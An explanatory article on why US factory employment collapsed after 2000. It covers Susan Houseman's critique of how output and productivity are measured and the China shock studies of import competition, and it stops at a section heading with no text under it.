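# Susan Houseman's Measurement Work and the China Shock Studies of US Factory Job Losses

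## The loss of US factory jobs after 2000 and why automation was blamed

Susan Houseman is a labor economist at the W.E. Upjohn Institute for Employment Research in Kalamazoo, Michigan. She has argued that many economists misread US manufacturing statistics when they concluded that automation, rather than foreign competition, had caused the loss of factory jobs.

US manufacturers employed about 17 million people in 2000 and 3.4 million fewer in 2007. Official statistics showed manufacturing output still growing over those years, so many economists inferred that factories had become able to make more with fewer people. Others suspected trade, because imports from China surged in the same period.

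### Factory employment since 1979

The number of US factory jobs peaked in 1979 at more than 19 million. Houseman (2018), in *Understanding the Decline of U.S. Manufacturing Employment*, follows the decline from one business-cycle peak to the next. Between 1979 and 1989 manufacturers shed 1.4 million jobs, or 7.4 percent, mostly in primary metals, textiles and apparel. Between 1989 and 2000 they shed about 700,000 more, but this second loss largely reflects a change in who employed the workers. Over the same years manufacturers took on an estimated one million more workers through temporary help agencies, and official statistics count such workers in the services sector even when they work in factories. If they had been counted as factory employees, manufacturing employment would have risen by 1.3 percent between 1989 and 2000.

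Factory employment often drops sharply in a recession, but until 2000 it had always recovered most or all of the loss in the expansion that followed. After 2000 it did not recover, and by 2007 a fifth of the jobs had gone. Employment fell further in the Great Recession of 2008–2009 and rebounded only slightly. By 2016, factories had lost nearly 5 million jobs since 2000, or more than 28 percent. Every manufacturing industry lost workers. The number of manufacturing establishments fell by more than 78,000, or 22 percent, between 2000 and 2014.

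Manufacturing employment held up better in some other rich countries. Houseman cites a US International Trade Commission analysis in which German manufacturing employment fell by almost 9 percent from 1998 to 2014 and South Korea's grew significantly. Japan's fell by about the same percentage as America's, but Japan's working-age population also shrank by more than 9 percent, while America's grew by more than 16 percent. German manufacturers could buy labor-saving machines too, so the comparison is somewhat hard to reconcile with a purely technological explanation, though the countries differ in many other ways.

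Manufacturing's share of employment has been falling for much longer than the number of factory jobs. The share peaked at 35 percent of private sector employment in 1953 and was just under 10 percent in 2016. *New Perspectives on the Decline of US Manufacturing Employment* (2018), by the trade economists Fort, Pierce and Schott, measured it against all non-farm employment and found a fall from 32 percent in 1948 to 8 percent in 2017. For most of that time, the share fell because employment was growing faster in the rest of the economy. The number of factory jobs collapsed only after 2000. Much of the argument over causes depends on which of these two declines a writer is trying to explain.

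The jobs have not come back. Manufacturing employment was at a low of 12.58 million in December 2025, according to the Bureau of Labor Statistics' *All Employees, Manufacturing (MANEMP)* series. Manufacturers had added 117,000 jobs by November 2026, according to the bureau's *The Employment Situation* (2026), bringing the total to about 12.7 million, roughly a quarter below its level in 2000. Even this small recovery is uncertain. In *A Manufacturing Employment Recovery?*, Chinn (2026) pointed out that a rival series from the payroll company ADP is essentially flat, and that employment of production and non-supervisory workers has barely recovered in the official figures.

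### How statisticians measure factory output

Economists usually measure an industry's output by its value added, meaning its sales minus the inputs it purchases. Statisticians use a price index called a price deflator to remove the effect of price changes from value added. The result is real value added, also called the industry's real GDP. Labor productivity is real value added per worker or per hour worked.

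In an invented example, ten workers at a factory make 1,000 lamps a year. The factory sells the lamps for $50 each and buys $20,000 of parts, so its value added is $30,000, or $3,000 per worker. The next year, the same ten workers make 1,000 lamps and the parts cost the same, but the lamps sell for $53. Value added rises to $33,000 in current dollars. If the lamps are no better, the extra $3,000 is inflation. The deflator for the factory's value added rises by 10 percent, so real value added stays at $30,000 and labor productivity does not change.

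Now suppose that the new lamp is brighter and that buyers value the improvement at $3. Statisticians then make a quality adjustment, recording the price as $50 instead of $53 so that the improvement counts as more output. The deflator stays flat, real value added rises by 10 percent to $33,000, and labor productivity rises from $3,000 to $3,300 per worker. The adjustment is sensible because buyers did get a better lamp, but productivity rose without anyone in the factory working faster or being replaced by a machine.

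By the official measure of real value added, manufacturing looked healthy for most of the postwar period. According to Houseman's calculations from the published data, it grew at 99 percent of the private sector's average rate from 1947 to 1979 and at 97 percent of it from 1979 to 2000. Between 2000 and 2007, while a fifth of the jobs disappeared, manufacturing output grew somewhat faster than private sector output. The two series parted only after the Great Recession: in 2016 private sector output was about 11 percent above its 2007 level, and manufacturing output was roughly where it had been. (Houseman's explanation for the earlier parity is that one industry, computers and electronics, drove the manufacturing figures.)

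In dollar terms, however, manufacturing's share of private sector GDP fell from 33 percent in 1953 to 13 percent in 2016, almost in step with its share of employment. A sector can keep pace in real terms while its dollar share shrinks only if its prices rise more slowly than prices elsewhere, and the official deflators for manufacturing and for the private sector have diverged since about 1980.

### The accounting identity

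Labor productivity is output divided by labor, so any two of the three growth rates fix the third. Employment growth equals output growth minus labor productivity growth:

g(L) = g(Y) − g(Y/L)

Here L is employment, Y is real value added, and g is the growth rate, measured as the change in the natural logarithm. If real value added grows by 3 percent and labor productivity by 4 percent, employment falls by about 1 percent.

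To explain a falling share of employment, one writes the equation for the whole private sector (T), writes it again for manufacturing (M), and subtracts:

g(L_T) − g(L_M) = [g(Y_T) − g(Y_M)] + [g(Y_M/L_M) − g(Y_T/L_T)]

The left side is how far manufacturing lags in employment growth. The first bracket is its shortfall in output growth, and the second is its lead in labor productivity growth. When the output shortfall is close to zero, the productivity lead must equal nearly the entire employment gap, because the equation has no other term.

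Houseman applied this calculation to the published figures for 1977 to 2016. Employment growth in manufacturing lagged the private sector average by about 2.5 percentage points a year. Slower output growth accounted for 15 percent of the gap (roughly 0.4 points) and faster productivity growth for the other 85 percent (roughly 2.1 points). From 2000 to 2007, published output grew faster in manufacturing than elsewhere, so productivity accounts for more than the whole gap in those years.

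A widely cited 2017 Ball State University report by Michael Hicks and Srikant Devaraj applied a variant of the identity to each industry and attributed most of the job losses from 2000 to 2010 to productivity growth. Houseman observes that research economists know such an identity cannot establish a cause, because it holds for every industry in every year, whatever happened there. Many of them still took the result as strong prima facie evidence and treated "productivity growth" as a synonym for "automation".

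### The case for automation

In its strongest form, the argument that automation eliminated the jobs relies on a claim about how economies develop as well as on arithmetic. Its proponents often compare manufacturing to farming. Machines displaced most American farm workers over the past century while farm productivity soared, and since people can eat only so much, the displaced workers went into other industries. Few people would call American agriculture a failure for that reason. In this view, factories are following the same path some decades later. People in a richer country buy all the appliances and furniture they want and spend the rest of their money on health care, education and restaurant meals.

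The long decline in manufacturing's share of jobs fits this explanation well. It began in the 1950s, decades before China exported much to the United States, and continued through periods of very different trade policy. Lawrence Edwards and Robert Lawrence wrote in 2013, in a passage that Fort and colleagues quote, that the share fell "irrespective of the changing developments in international trade flows". Houseman cites Brad DeLong, writing in 2017, as an economist who allows trade some part in the decline but considers that part small and the decline inevitable. There are also well-documented cases of the mechanism. In steel, research by Allan Collard-Wexler and Jan De Loecker linked the arrival of mini-mills, which make steel from scrap in electric furnaces, to later gains in output and declines in employment.

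A steady trend does not obviously explain a sudden drop. Fort and colleagues found that manufacturing employment fell by 12 percent from 1979 to 2000 and by 25 percent from 2000 to 2012. *Supporting manufacturing employment*, from the Economic Policy Institute, a Washington think tank, raises this objection to the economist Jason Furman, who emphasizes manufacturing's falling share of employment and the structural forces behind it. The institute grants that technology and changing tastes push that share down in any growing country. But the United States grew richer faster between 1965 and 2000 than it has since, and the number of factory jobs stayed between roughly 17.0 and 19.5 million throughout those 35 years.

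Defenders of the automation explanation can point out that output growth slowed substantially after 2000, both in manufacturing and in the private sector generally. If factory labor productivity kept rising at its old pace while output growth slowed, the identity implies that the number of jobs had to fall, even without a new wave of automation or a shock from abroad. This argument is coherent, but it does not explain why output growth slowed, and how much of the 20 percent job loss it can account for depends on whether the productivity figures measure what they appear to measure.

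### Why demand also has to be weak

Rising productivity does not by itself reduce employment. Suppose, leaving aside the cost of parts, that a new machine lets five workers at the lamp factory make the 1,000 lamps that used to take ten. If the factory still sells 1,000 lamps, five people lose their jobs. But lamps that cost less to make should also sell for less, and a lower price attracts more buyers. If the price halves and sales double to 2,000, the factory keeps all ten workers, and if sales rise further, it hires more.

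So the automation explanation depends on a second claim, that demand for manufactured goods rises only slightly when prices fall. The comparison with farming is used mainly to support this claim, since people don't eat twice as much bread when it is cheap.

Fort and colleagues state the condition for automation to reduce factory jobs as consumers devoting a constant share of their spending to manufactured goods. If that share is measured in dollars, it has to fall, not stay constant. When the price of lamps halves and buyers spend the same amount on them, they buy twice as many, and the factory needs as many workers as before. Manufacturing's share of private sector GDP did fall by 20 percentage points, which is consistent with the automation explanation. But it would also have fallen if Americans had kept buying goods and switched to foreign ones, since GDP counts only what the country produces.

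Consumption data give a more direct check on whether demand for manufactured goods was becoming saturated. Houseman notes that before 2000, real US consumption of manufactured goods grew more slowly than real consumption of services, as one would expect if it was. Since 2000 it has grown faster, which is hard to reconcile with saturated demand in the years when the number of factory jobs collapsed. However, real consumption is calculated using price indexes that adjust for quality, so some of the growth may reflect better goods rather than more of them.

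### Record output as an argument in 2026

People who doubt that American industry is in decline still point first to its output. In 2016 the *New York Times* reporter Binyamin Appelbaum wrote that manufacturing could have no revival "because there has been no collapse", and cited record inflation-adjusted production. Dave Hebert of the American Institute for Economic Research made much the same case in a June 2026 podcast interview, the Mackinac Center's *‘We need to unleash American workers, not protect them’*. He called talk of a hollowed-out sector misinformation, said output was "near to, if not exceeding, historic highs", and compared the loss of jobs to what happened in farming.

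"Near" is fair, at least by one current measure. In the Federal Reserve's *Industrial Production and Capacity Utilization* (2026), the index of manufacturing production was 98.3 in June and 98.4 in September, where 100 is the 2017 average. This index differs from real value added. The Fed compiles it from physical quantities, such as tons of steel, where it can get them. For many other industries, it infers output from production workers' hours, then corrects the estimates against annual data. Chinn (2026), in *Manufacturing Triumph Not So Triumphant*, calculated that the latest correction cut the rise in manufacturing production since January 2025 from 4 percent to 2.6 percent.

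The growth is also uneven. In the September figures, which predate that correction, manufacturing production was 1.1 percent higher than a year earlier. Production of computer and electronic products rose 9.5 percent over the same period, while manufacturing production excluding computers, communications equipment and semiconductors rose 0.7 percent.

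## Houseman's measurement work, 2010 to 2018

The gap between computers and the rest of manufacturing is central to Houseman's criticism of the official figures. But her 2010 paper with three Federal Reserve economists was mainly about a different problem, the prices of the parts and materials that factories buy abroad.

### Offshoring bias

Houseman gave a hypothetical example of the problem in an interview, Mahon's *Susan Houseman on measuring manufacturing productivity* (2012). An automaker switches from an American tire supplier to one in Mexico that charges half as much. If statisticians miss the price drop, the automaker appears in their figures to make the same car with only two tires.

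Government price surveys miss the saving when a factory switches from an American supplier to a cheaper foreign one. The Bureau of Labor Statistics surveys American producers about what they charge and, separately, importers about what they pay. Both surveys track the price of each item at a single firm over time. If American and Mexican tires both go up by 2 percent in a year, the surveys record both increases correctly, but nobody compares the price of the Mexican tire with that of the American one it replaced. The Bureau of Economic Analysis (BEA), which compiles GDP, uses both sets of prices to deflate what factories spend on inputs, so the saving never enters the deflator. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues (2010) note in *Offshoring Bias in U.S. Manufacturing* that adding new suppliers to the surveys sooner would not help, because a newly sampled item has no earlier price to compare with.

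The lamp factory from the previous section sold 1,000 lamps for $50 each and bought $20,000 of parts. If it switches to a foreign supplier that charges 40 percent less, the same parts cost $12,000. With a correct deflator, real value added would stay at $30,000, since ten workers are still making the same lamps from the same parts. But if statisticians miss the price drop, they conclude that the factory is using 40 percent fewer parts. Real value added then seems to rise to $38,000, and labor productivity from $3,000 to $3,800 per worker. If the old American supplier lays people off, the figures show jobs disappearing while productivity rises, although trade caused the layoffs.

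To estimate the size of this bias, Houseman, Kurz and colleagues used a formula by Erwin Diewert and Alice Nakamura for the true change in an input's price:

P(t)/P(t−1) = (1 + i) − (1 + i) × [s(t) − s(t−1)] × d

Here i is the rate at which both suppliers raise their prices, s is the cheaper supplier's share of the quantity bought, and d is its discount. Official indexes record only 1 + i, so the rest of the formula is the bias. The bias grows with the cheaper supplier's gain in share times its discount, so a cheap supplier whose share is stable causes none. In 2006, for example, the deflator for farm, construction and mining machinery rose 3.5 percent. Developing countries gained almost 3.5 percentage points of share at a discount of roughly 40 percent, which gives a bias of 1.4 points and a true increase of about 2.1 percent.

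The paper's import figures allow a rough estimate of the bias for manufacturing as a whole. The imported share of factories' materials rose from under 17 percent in 1997 to 25 percent in 2007, and developing countries' discounts were about 30 to 50 percent, according to case studies and press reports. If the whole eight-point gain had come at those discounts, the official indexes would have overstated the rise in input prices by 2.4 to 4 percentage points over the decade, leaving inflation aside. Some of the gain went to middle-income countries with smaller discounts, which lowers the estimate. But the formula requires shares of quantity, and shares measured in dollars understate a shift to cheap suppliers, so the estimate could also be too low.

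The discount is the weak point of the method because nobody observes it directly. Houseman, Kurz and colleagues estimated it in several ways from the Bureau of Labor Statistics' import records. Within narrowly defined products, goods from developing countries cost 63 percent less on average than goods from advanced ones, but some of that difference must reflect lower quality. When an importing firm added a developing country to its existing suppliers of a product, the discount was 44 percent. A statistical adjustment for quality reduced the average discount to about 25 percent. All these comparisons are between foreign countries, so the estimates also depend on the assumption that American suppliers charged about the same as suppliers in other advanced economies.

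Across this range of discounts, the paper found that official statistics overstated growth in manufacturing's real value added by 0.2 to 0.5 percentage points a year from 1997 to 2007. They also overstated growth in multifactor productivity, which measures output relative to all inputs, not just labor, by 0.1 to 0.2 points.

Recorded value added was growing by about 3 percent a year, so correcting the bias alone could not change the sector's growth from strong to weak. The bias matters much more outside the computer industry, where the correction lowered already slow growth from 0.86 percent a year to between 0.44 and 0.75 percent.

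### Temporary workers and productivity

Leaving temporary agency workers out of factory employment counts also distorts measured labor productivity. When a factory replaces its own employees with agency workers, its recorded labor falls even if the same number of people work there.

No agency systematically recorded where these people worked. Dey, Houseman and Polivka (2007), in *Outsourcing to Staffing Services*, estimated how many worked in manufacturing by combining a large survey of employers, which showed the occupations of staffing agency workers, with small household surveys that asked where the workers had been assigned. Their estimate rose from about 419,000 in 1989 to more than 1.4 million in 2000. The increase hid the slight growth of the factory workforce and inflated labor productivity growth by about 0.5 percentage points a year, or 14 percent of the recorded growth. *Measuring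 Temporary Labor Outsourcing in U.S. Manufacturing*, which covers 1972 to 1997 and uses a different method, also found that temporary workers partly explain why factory employment looked flat in the 1990s.

Agency workers explain little of the fall in factory jobs after 2000. According to Dey, Houseman and Polivka's *Manufacturers' Outsourcing to Staffing Services* (2012), agency workers added 8.2 percent to factories' own employment in 2000 and 9.2 percent in 2006, when that employment was much smaller. If anything, counting them makes the break at 2000 sharper, because the combined total grew slightly in the decade before the collapse.

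### The computer industry's effect

The computer industry distorts manufacturing's measured growth far more than either of these problems. In *Measuring Manufacturing*, Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon (2015) recalculated that growth without the industry. Real value added in manufacturing grew by 3.6 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, compared with 2.9 percent for the whole economy. Without computers, it grew by 1.2 percent a year, a third of the published rate, but the industry accounted for only 10 to 13 percent of manufacturing's value added in dollars.

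The exact figures depend on when the economists downloaded their data, because the BEA revises its accounts. In the 2010 paper, growth over the same years was 3.0 percent with computers and 0.9 percent without them. In both versions, though, excluding computers removes about two-thirds of the growth.

The cause is quality adjustment. From 1997 to 2011, the official producer price index fell by 52 percent a year for microprocessors, 36 percent for portable computers and 28 percent for desktops. These declines largely reflect improvements in quality rather than lower purchase prices. Houseman thinks the statistical agencies are right to adjust for quality, but she warns that the results are sensitive to the method.

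Houseman objects to reading the resulting productivity growth as automation. A new computer can count as several older ones in the output statistics without taking much less labor to assemble. The improvements came largely from research and design, and factories in this industry had automated their production decades earlier. Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon acknowledge that manufacturers had to change their processes to make the better chips, so product improvement and automation are not entirely separate. But better products displace workers only if customers buy fewer of them, and Houseman told Mahon that if anything people were buying more.

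Despite this growth, the United States was losing ground to other countries in computer manufacturing. Its share of the world's personal computer production fell from an estimated 12 percent in 2001 to about 5 percent in 2012, and its share of semiconductor capacity fell from 19 percent in 2000 to 13 percent in 2013. The industry had lost 39 percent of its jobs since 1997, compared with 30 percent for all manufacturing.

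The combination of fast-growing measured output and falling employment can mislead researchers, as Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon showed with state data. They wanted to isolate changes in demand, because a state's factories should produce more and hire more people when demand for their products rises. To do this, they predicted each state's output growth from the national growth of its industries in 1997–2007. With computers included, 1 percent more output went with only 0.06 percent more jobs, which would suggest that helping manufacturers grow does nothing for employment. Without computers, the estimate was 1.07 percent, but it was very imprecise. Leaving out Alaska, Hawaii and the District of Columbia, which have tiny manufacturing sectors, gave a more precise estimate of 0.69 percent.

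### The 2018 decomposition

In her 2018 paper, Houseman applied the same exclusion to the accounting identity behind the automation argument, dropping the computer industry from both manufacturing and the private sector. For 1977 to 2016, the gap in employment growth between the two barely changed, from 2.5 percentage points a year to 2.6. But the shortfall in manufacturing output growth rose from about 0.4 points to about 1.6, leaving 1.0 points attributable to productivity. Productivity's share of the gap fell from 85 percent to 39 percent.

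| Period | Employment gap without computers (points a year) | Productivity's share, with computers | Productivity's share, without computers |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1977–2016 | 2.6 | 85.3% | 39.1% |
| 1979–1989 | 3.2 | 80.5% | 52.2% |
| 1989–2000 | 2.2 | 113.5% | 18.5% |
| 2000–2007 | 3.6 | 103.7% | 74.5% |
| 2007–2016 | 1.9 | 33.4% | −2.0% |

A share above 100 percent means that output grew faster in manufacturing than elsewhere, and a negative share means that productivity grew more slowly.

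The long-run result seriously weakens these figures as evidence for automation. Houseman concludes that, without the computer industry, the figures provide no prima facie evidence that productivity growth was mainly responsible for the relative and absolute decline in factory jobs. Her table supports this conclusion less well for the years when the jobs collapsed. From 2000 to 2007, productivity still accounts for about three-quarters of the gap without computers, or 2.7 points a year out of 3.6. Correcting for offshoring bias would lower the 2.7 points by only about 0.1 to 0.4, if the estimates for 1997 to 2007 apply.

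For those years, her case depends less on removing computers than on what else can raise measured productivity. She describes a study by Thomas Holmes of wooden bedroom and dining room furniture, which takes a lot of skilled handwork. Between 1997 and 2007, as imports from Asia surged, most of the large plants closed and employment halved. Holmes looked into two very large plants that survived. One made furniture that customers assembled themselves and had mechanized its finishing. The other was importing all its wooden furniture from China. When labor-intensive plants close and the rest send their labor-intensive work abroad, output per remaining worker rises even if nobody buys a new machine. The decomposition cannot show how much of the 2.7 points came about this way.

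Martin Baily and Barry Bosworth had found an even stronger effect in 2014. In their figures, labor productivity in manufacturing outside the computer industry grew at virtually the same rate as in the private sector in every period they examined between 1987 and 2011, so productivity would explain none of the employment gap. Houseman found somewhat faster growth in manufacturing and suggests that later BEA revisions explain part of the difference.

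Dropping any fast-growing industry from these calculations lowers the average, but no other industry has nearly as large an effect as computers. Computers grew by 22 percent a year from 1997 to 2007, while the next fastest industry, petroleum and coal products, grew by less than 5 percent. Dropping an industry with 12 percent of manufacturing's value added would lower manufacturing's annual growth from 3.6 percent to about 3.4 percent if that industry grew by 5 percent a year, and to about 1.1 percent if it grew by 22 percent.

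The objection is reasonable when someone treats the lower figure as manufacturing's true growth rate, because computers are manufactured goods and their improvement was worth a great deal to buyers. The figure without computers is still useful because it covers nearly nine-tenths of the sector and most of its workers.

### The Ball State report

Hicks and Devaraj's Ball State report, *The Myth and the Reality of Manufacturing in America* (2015, updated in 2017), relies on the same kind of arithmetic. In a commentary, Ball State's Center for Business and Economic Research attributed 87 percent of the job losses from 2000 to 2010 to productivity and said the answer came from "a bit of algebra and data".

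Houseman's reply focuses on the method's results for the computer industry. Hicks and Devaraj calculated that productivity growth left 3.9 million jobs there unfilled between 2000 and 2010, more than five times as many as the industry lost. She calls this absurd. The figure is based on how many workers the industry would have needed in 2010 if each had produced only as much real output as in 2000. It is so large because one computer from 2010 counts as many computers from 2000, but no factory would ever have hired those workers.

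She also doubts that such calculations can measure trade's role. They require import prices, and the official import price indexes miss the savings when buyers switch to suppliers in cheaper countries, so researchers understate how fast the real volume of imports grew. The calculations also ignore supply chains. If imported furniture causes an American furniture plant to close, the sawmill that supplied it loses business too, but an industry-by-industry calculation does not count the sawmill's losses as an effect of trade.

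In *The Myth and Reality of Manufacturing in America*, Campbell (2017) raised a different problem, the choice of 2000 as the starting point. He noted that productivity growth was, if anything, slower after 2000 than before. By the same method, factory employment would have grown by 60 percent between 1987 and 2000 if productivity had not grown, yet the number of factory jobs was fairly stable in those years. If fast productivity growth did not cause a collapse then, it is hard to see how similar or slower growth could by itself explain the one that followed.

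### The productivity slowdown

In the official figures, productivity no longer grows faster in manufacturing than in the overall economy. According to NBER's *Product Quality Improvement and US Manufacturing Productivity*, multifactor productivity grew by 1.2 percent a year in manufacturing and 0.9 percent a year in the overall economy from 1987 to 2009. From 2009 to 2023, it fell slightly in manufacturing but grew by 0.8 percent a year in the overall economy.

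The computer industry was again largely responsible. Its deflators were falling more slowly, partly because Intel changed how it priced its older chips. Houseman found that manufacturing output excluding the computer industry was more than 6 percent lower in 2016 than in 2007. Manufacturing's share of employment still kept falling, and Dicandia (2026), in *Trends in Manufacturing in the United States*, attributes this decline to fewer workers entering the sector.

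In *Why Is Manufacturing Productivity Growth So Low?* (2026), Atalay, Hortaçsu and colleagues confirm that a few computer-related industries account for nearly all of manufacturing's measured multifactor productivity growth since 1987, and for the later decline in that growth. But they think the official figures are now too low. For rapidly changing products, consumer price indexes show less inflation than the producer and import price indexes that statisticians use as deflators, which suggests that the deflators miss many improvements in quality. They estimate that official statistics understate productivity growth by 1.4 percentage points a year in durable goods and 0.3 points in nondurable goods.

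These corrections go in the opposite direction from offshoring bias and are considerably larger. If they are right, American manufacturing has performed better than Houseman's figures suggest. But they lend little support to the automation argument, because the missing growth consists of better products, which do not necessarily take fewer workers to make.

### What the authors asked statistical agencies to publish

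Houseman, Bartik and Sturgeon mainly wanted the agencies to publish real output and productivity for manufacturing without the computer-related industries, next to the usual totals, and to explain to users how deflators affect the figures. They also asked for systematic comparisons between American industries and their foreign competitors, because fast growth in real value added had proved a poor guide to competitiveness.

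Houseman and her coauthors worried about a proposal to reclassify as manufacturers the companies that design and sell goods but contract out the production, such as many chip designers. The statistical agencies had postponed the change indefinitely. If it ever went ahead, Houseman and her coauthors wanted separate figures for these companies, so that readers could distinguish them from companies that run factories.

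The authors also asked for research. They suspected that the computer deflators might overstate the benefit to buyers, because people sometimes upgrade only to keep up with everyone else's software. They questioned whether statisticians should credit all the gains from better design to the place where a product is assembled. Under the existing method, closing a computer assembly plant could reduce measured real output far more than closing a car plant of similar size, even if the computer's designers stayed in the United States.

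To address offshoring bias, both groups of authors supported a new price index proposed by the economist William Alterman. It would be based on a survey of the businesses that buy inputs instead of those that sell them. A buyer can report what it paid for tires before and after changing suppliers, wherever the tires came from, so the index would include the saving directly. In 2012 Houseman said the Bureau of Labor Statistics was considering the idea, and in 2015 she and her coauthors were still calling for a pilot.

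## The China shock studies of 2013 to 2016 and their follow-ups

Houseman's corrections weaken the case that automation caused the factory job losses, but they do not show how many jobs were lost because of trade. Other economists studied this by comparing places or industries that faced more Chinese competition with those that faced less. In 2007 dollars, US imports from China rose from $26 billion in 1991 to $330 billion in 2007, while US exports to China grew only from $10 billion to $57 billion.

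### Import exposure by commuting zone

Autor, Dorn and Hanson (2013), in *The China Syndrome*, divided the mainland United States into 722 commuting zones, groups of counties that each form one local labor market. They measured a zone's import exposure by assigning each industry's import growth to the places where its workers were:

ΔIPW(i) = Σ_j [L(i,j) / L(US,j)] × [ΔM(j) / L(i)]

Here L(i,j) is employment in industry j in zone i at the start of the period, L(US,j) is the industry's national employment, L(i) is the zone's total employment, and ΔM(j) is the growth in US imports of that industry's goods from China. The sum runs over all manufacturing industries.

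Suppose a zone has 100,000 workers, including 5,000 furniture makers, who are 5 percent of the national furniture workforce. If furniture imports from China grow by $1 billion, the formula assigns $50 million of that to the zone, or $500 for each worker in the zone.

The import figures are dollar values from United Nations trade records, converted to 2007 dollars. The authors did not deflate each industry's imports with its own price index because suitable industry import prices did not exist. The measure therefore does not rely on the official import price indexes that Houseman criticized.

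A zone's exposure depends more on what its factories make than on manufacturing's share of local employment, which explains less than a quarter of the variation in exposure. Among large zones, San Jose and Providence were the most exposed, and Orlando, New Orleans and Washington the least.

### The instrument and its assumptions

Simply comparing import growth with job losses would understate the harm. When Americans want more furniture, they buy more from both Chinese and American factories, so imports and jobs can rise together. Autor and colleagues therefore used an instrumental variable, a second measure that predicts import exposure but should not reflect American demand. They recalculated exposure using Chinese exports to eight other rich countries (Australia, Denmark, Finland, Germany, Japan, New Zealand, Spain and Switzerland). They also used employment figures from ten years earlier,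 in case employers had already adjusted to the competition they expected.

The instrument is valid only if Chinese goods gained ground in the same industries across rich countries because of changes in China, such as higher productivity and lower trade costs. The authors consider several ways this could be false. Demand for some products may have risen in all rich countries at the same time, which would make the estimated job losses too small. This is most likely for computers, and leaving them out made the estimate larger. Slow productivity growth among American producers may also have led both Americans and Europeans to buy from China instead.

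The most important possibility for the automation debate is that new technology weakened labor-intensive industries throughout the rich world and left them open to Chinese competition, so that automation caused the imports. Autor and colleagues say they cannot categorically reject this, but they argue that China's own transformation is the more likely cause, since its manufacturing productivity grew by about 8 percent a year from 1998 to 2007, roughly twice the American rate.

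They also tested whether the exposed zones were already declining before Chinese imports arrived. In the 1970s, zones that would later face more Chinese competition did better than others in manufacturing employment, and in the 1980s they did only slightly worse.

### From a local effect to a quarter of the decline

In the paper's preferred estimate, a $1,000 rise in import exposure per worker over a decade reduced the share of working-age people employed in manufacturing by 0.596 percentage points. From 2000 to 2007, exposure grew by about $1,000 more in a zone at the 75th percentile of exposure growth than in one at the 25th, and the more exposed zone lost about 4.5 percent more of its factory jobs. Without the instrument, the estimated reduction is only 0.171 points.

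To estimate how much of the national decline imports could explain, Autor, Dorn, and Hanson multiplied the local effect by the national rise in exposure. Exposure rose by $1,839 per worker from 2000 to 2007, which implies a fall of 1.10 points in manufacturing's share of the working-age population. The actual fall was 2.00 points, so imports would explain 55 percent of it. But the instrument captures the effect of changes in China's supply, and some of the import growth came from American demand, so they counted only the 48 percent of the variation in exposure that they attributed to supply.

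| Period | Share of decline explained, all import growth | Share explained, supply-driven part only | Factory jobs lost, supply-driven part |
|---|---|---|---|
| 1990–2000 | 33% | 16% | 548,000 |
| 2000–2007 | 55% | 26% | 982,000 |
| 1990–2007 | 44% | 21% | 1.53 million |

The paper's abstract gives the share for 1990 to 2007 as one-quarter, which is a generous rounding of 21 percent.

Few of the people who lost factory jobs seem to have moved away or found other work nearby. A $1,000 rise in exposure reduced the share of working-age adults with any job by 0.77 percentage points. The drop was 1.11 points for people who had never attended college and 0.42 points for those who had. Wages fell outside manufacturing, probably because laid-off factory workers competed for those jobs while local demand for services weakened. Annual wage income fell by about $549 per working-age adult, and government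 transfers rose by only $58 per resident.

### PNTR and the NTR gap

Pierce and Schott (2016), in *The Surprisingly Swift Decline of US Manufacturing Employment*, studied one change in American policy. Since 1980 the United States had charged Chinese goods the same low tariffs as goods from most other countries, but the president had to renew this treatment every year, and Congress could object. Without renewal, tariffs would have jumped to rates that mostly dated from the Smoot-Hawley Tariff Act of 1930. In 1999 the higher rates averaged 37 percent, compared with the 4 percent importers paid.

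The threat was serious enough to affect business decisions. The House of Representatives voted on revoking China's status every year from 1990 to 2001. The House passed the motion three times, but it failed in the Senate. A Mattel representative told Congress that the risk was perhaps small but a 70 percent tariff on toys would be catastrophic. In October 2000 Congress passed permanent normal trade relations (PNTR), which took effect when China joined the World Trade Organization at the end of 2001. Importers paid the same tariffs as before, but investing in a factory or a supplier relationship in China became much safer.

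Pierce and Schott measured how much this mattered to each industry by its NTR gap, the tariff it would have faced without renewal minus the tariff it faced. The gap averaged 33 percentage points and varied widely across industries. About 79 percent of the variation came from the old non-renewal rates, which Congress could not have set in response to job losses 70 years later.

They then used data from 1990 to 2007 to compare employment in industries with large and small gaps before and after PNTR. They controlled for other changes, including the end of textile quotas, the technology bust and China's own reforms. An industry with a gap of 40 points ended up with about 8 percent less employment, relative to its earlier level, than one with a gap of 23 points. On average across manufacturing, the estimate implies employment about 14 percent lower than in a hypothetical industry with no gap.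 The relationship appeared only after 2001.

The comparison with Europe helps separate the effects of trade from those of new technology, which Autor and colleagues could not fully do. The European Union had given China the equivalent of PNTR in 1980, so China's trade status there did not change in 2001. If new technology had been destroying jobs in the same industries across the rich world, European employment should have fallen in the industries with large American NTR gaps. Pierce and Schott found a strong pattern of this kind in the United States but none in the European Union. Stronger job protection might have delayed some European layoffs, but a technology that both economies shared still cannot easily explain the contrast.

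PNTR could reduce American factory jobs through three channels:

- American companies could move production to China or buy from suppliers there.
- Chinese producers could invest in selling more to the United States.
- American factories could switch to methods or products that required less labor.

In products affected by the US grant of permanent normal trade relations (PNTR) to China, imports from China rose by roughly 19 percent relative to imports from elsewhere. The response among exporters in China was clearest at foreign-owned companies, which suggests that some American companies had moved production there.

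The third channel means that automation and trade are not always rival explanations. Pierce and Schott cite the owners of a plastic parts plant who responded to foreign competition by investing several million dollars in robotics and other equipment, doubling capacity without hiring anyone. In plants that stayed open, PNTR raised capital per worker by about 10 percent. But they found no significant increase in total capital, either in these plants or in whole industries, so capital per worker may have risen largely because there were fewer workers.

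### Supply links and local spending

Imports can also reduce employment at businesses that do not compete with them, such as a sawmill that supplied a now-closed furniture plant. Pierce and Schott found that plants cut employment when their customers' industries had large NTR gaps, and that this effect was about as large as that of a plant's own gap.

Acemoglu, Autor and colleagues (2016), in *Import Competition and the Great US Employment Sag of the 2000s*, compared manufacturing industries and estimated that direct competition from China eliminated about 560,000 US factory jobs between 1999 and 2011. Including the effects of supply links raised the estimate to 985,000 jobs in manufacturing and 1.98 million in the whole economy, according to *The China Shock*, a review by the Washington think tank CSIS.

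Laid-off workers spend less at shops and restaurants, which then need fewer employees, but they also become available to other employers, who may expand. To include both effects, Acemoglu and colleagues compared commuting zones instead of industries, and their estimate rose to about 2.4 million lost jobs. They concluded that the loss of spending outweighed any hiring by other employers in the same zone.

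Their industry data also show that the damage lasted. NBER's *Import Competition and the Great U.S. Employment Sag* (2014) notes that the manufacturers most exposed to import competition from 1999 to 2007 kept losing jobs rapidly even after that competition eased.

### Why relative effects do not add up to a national total

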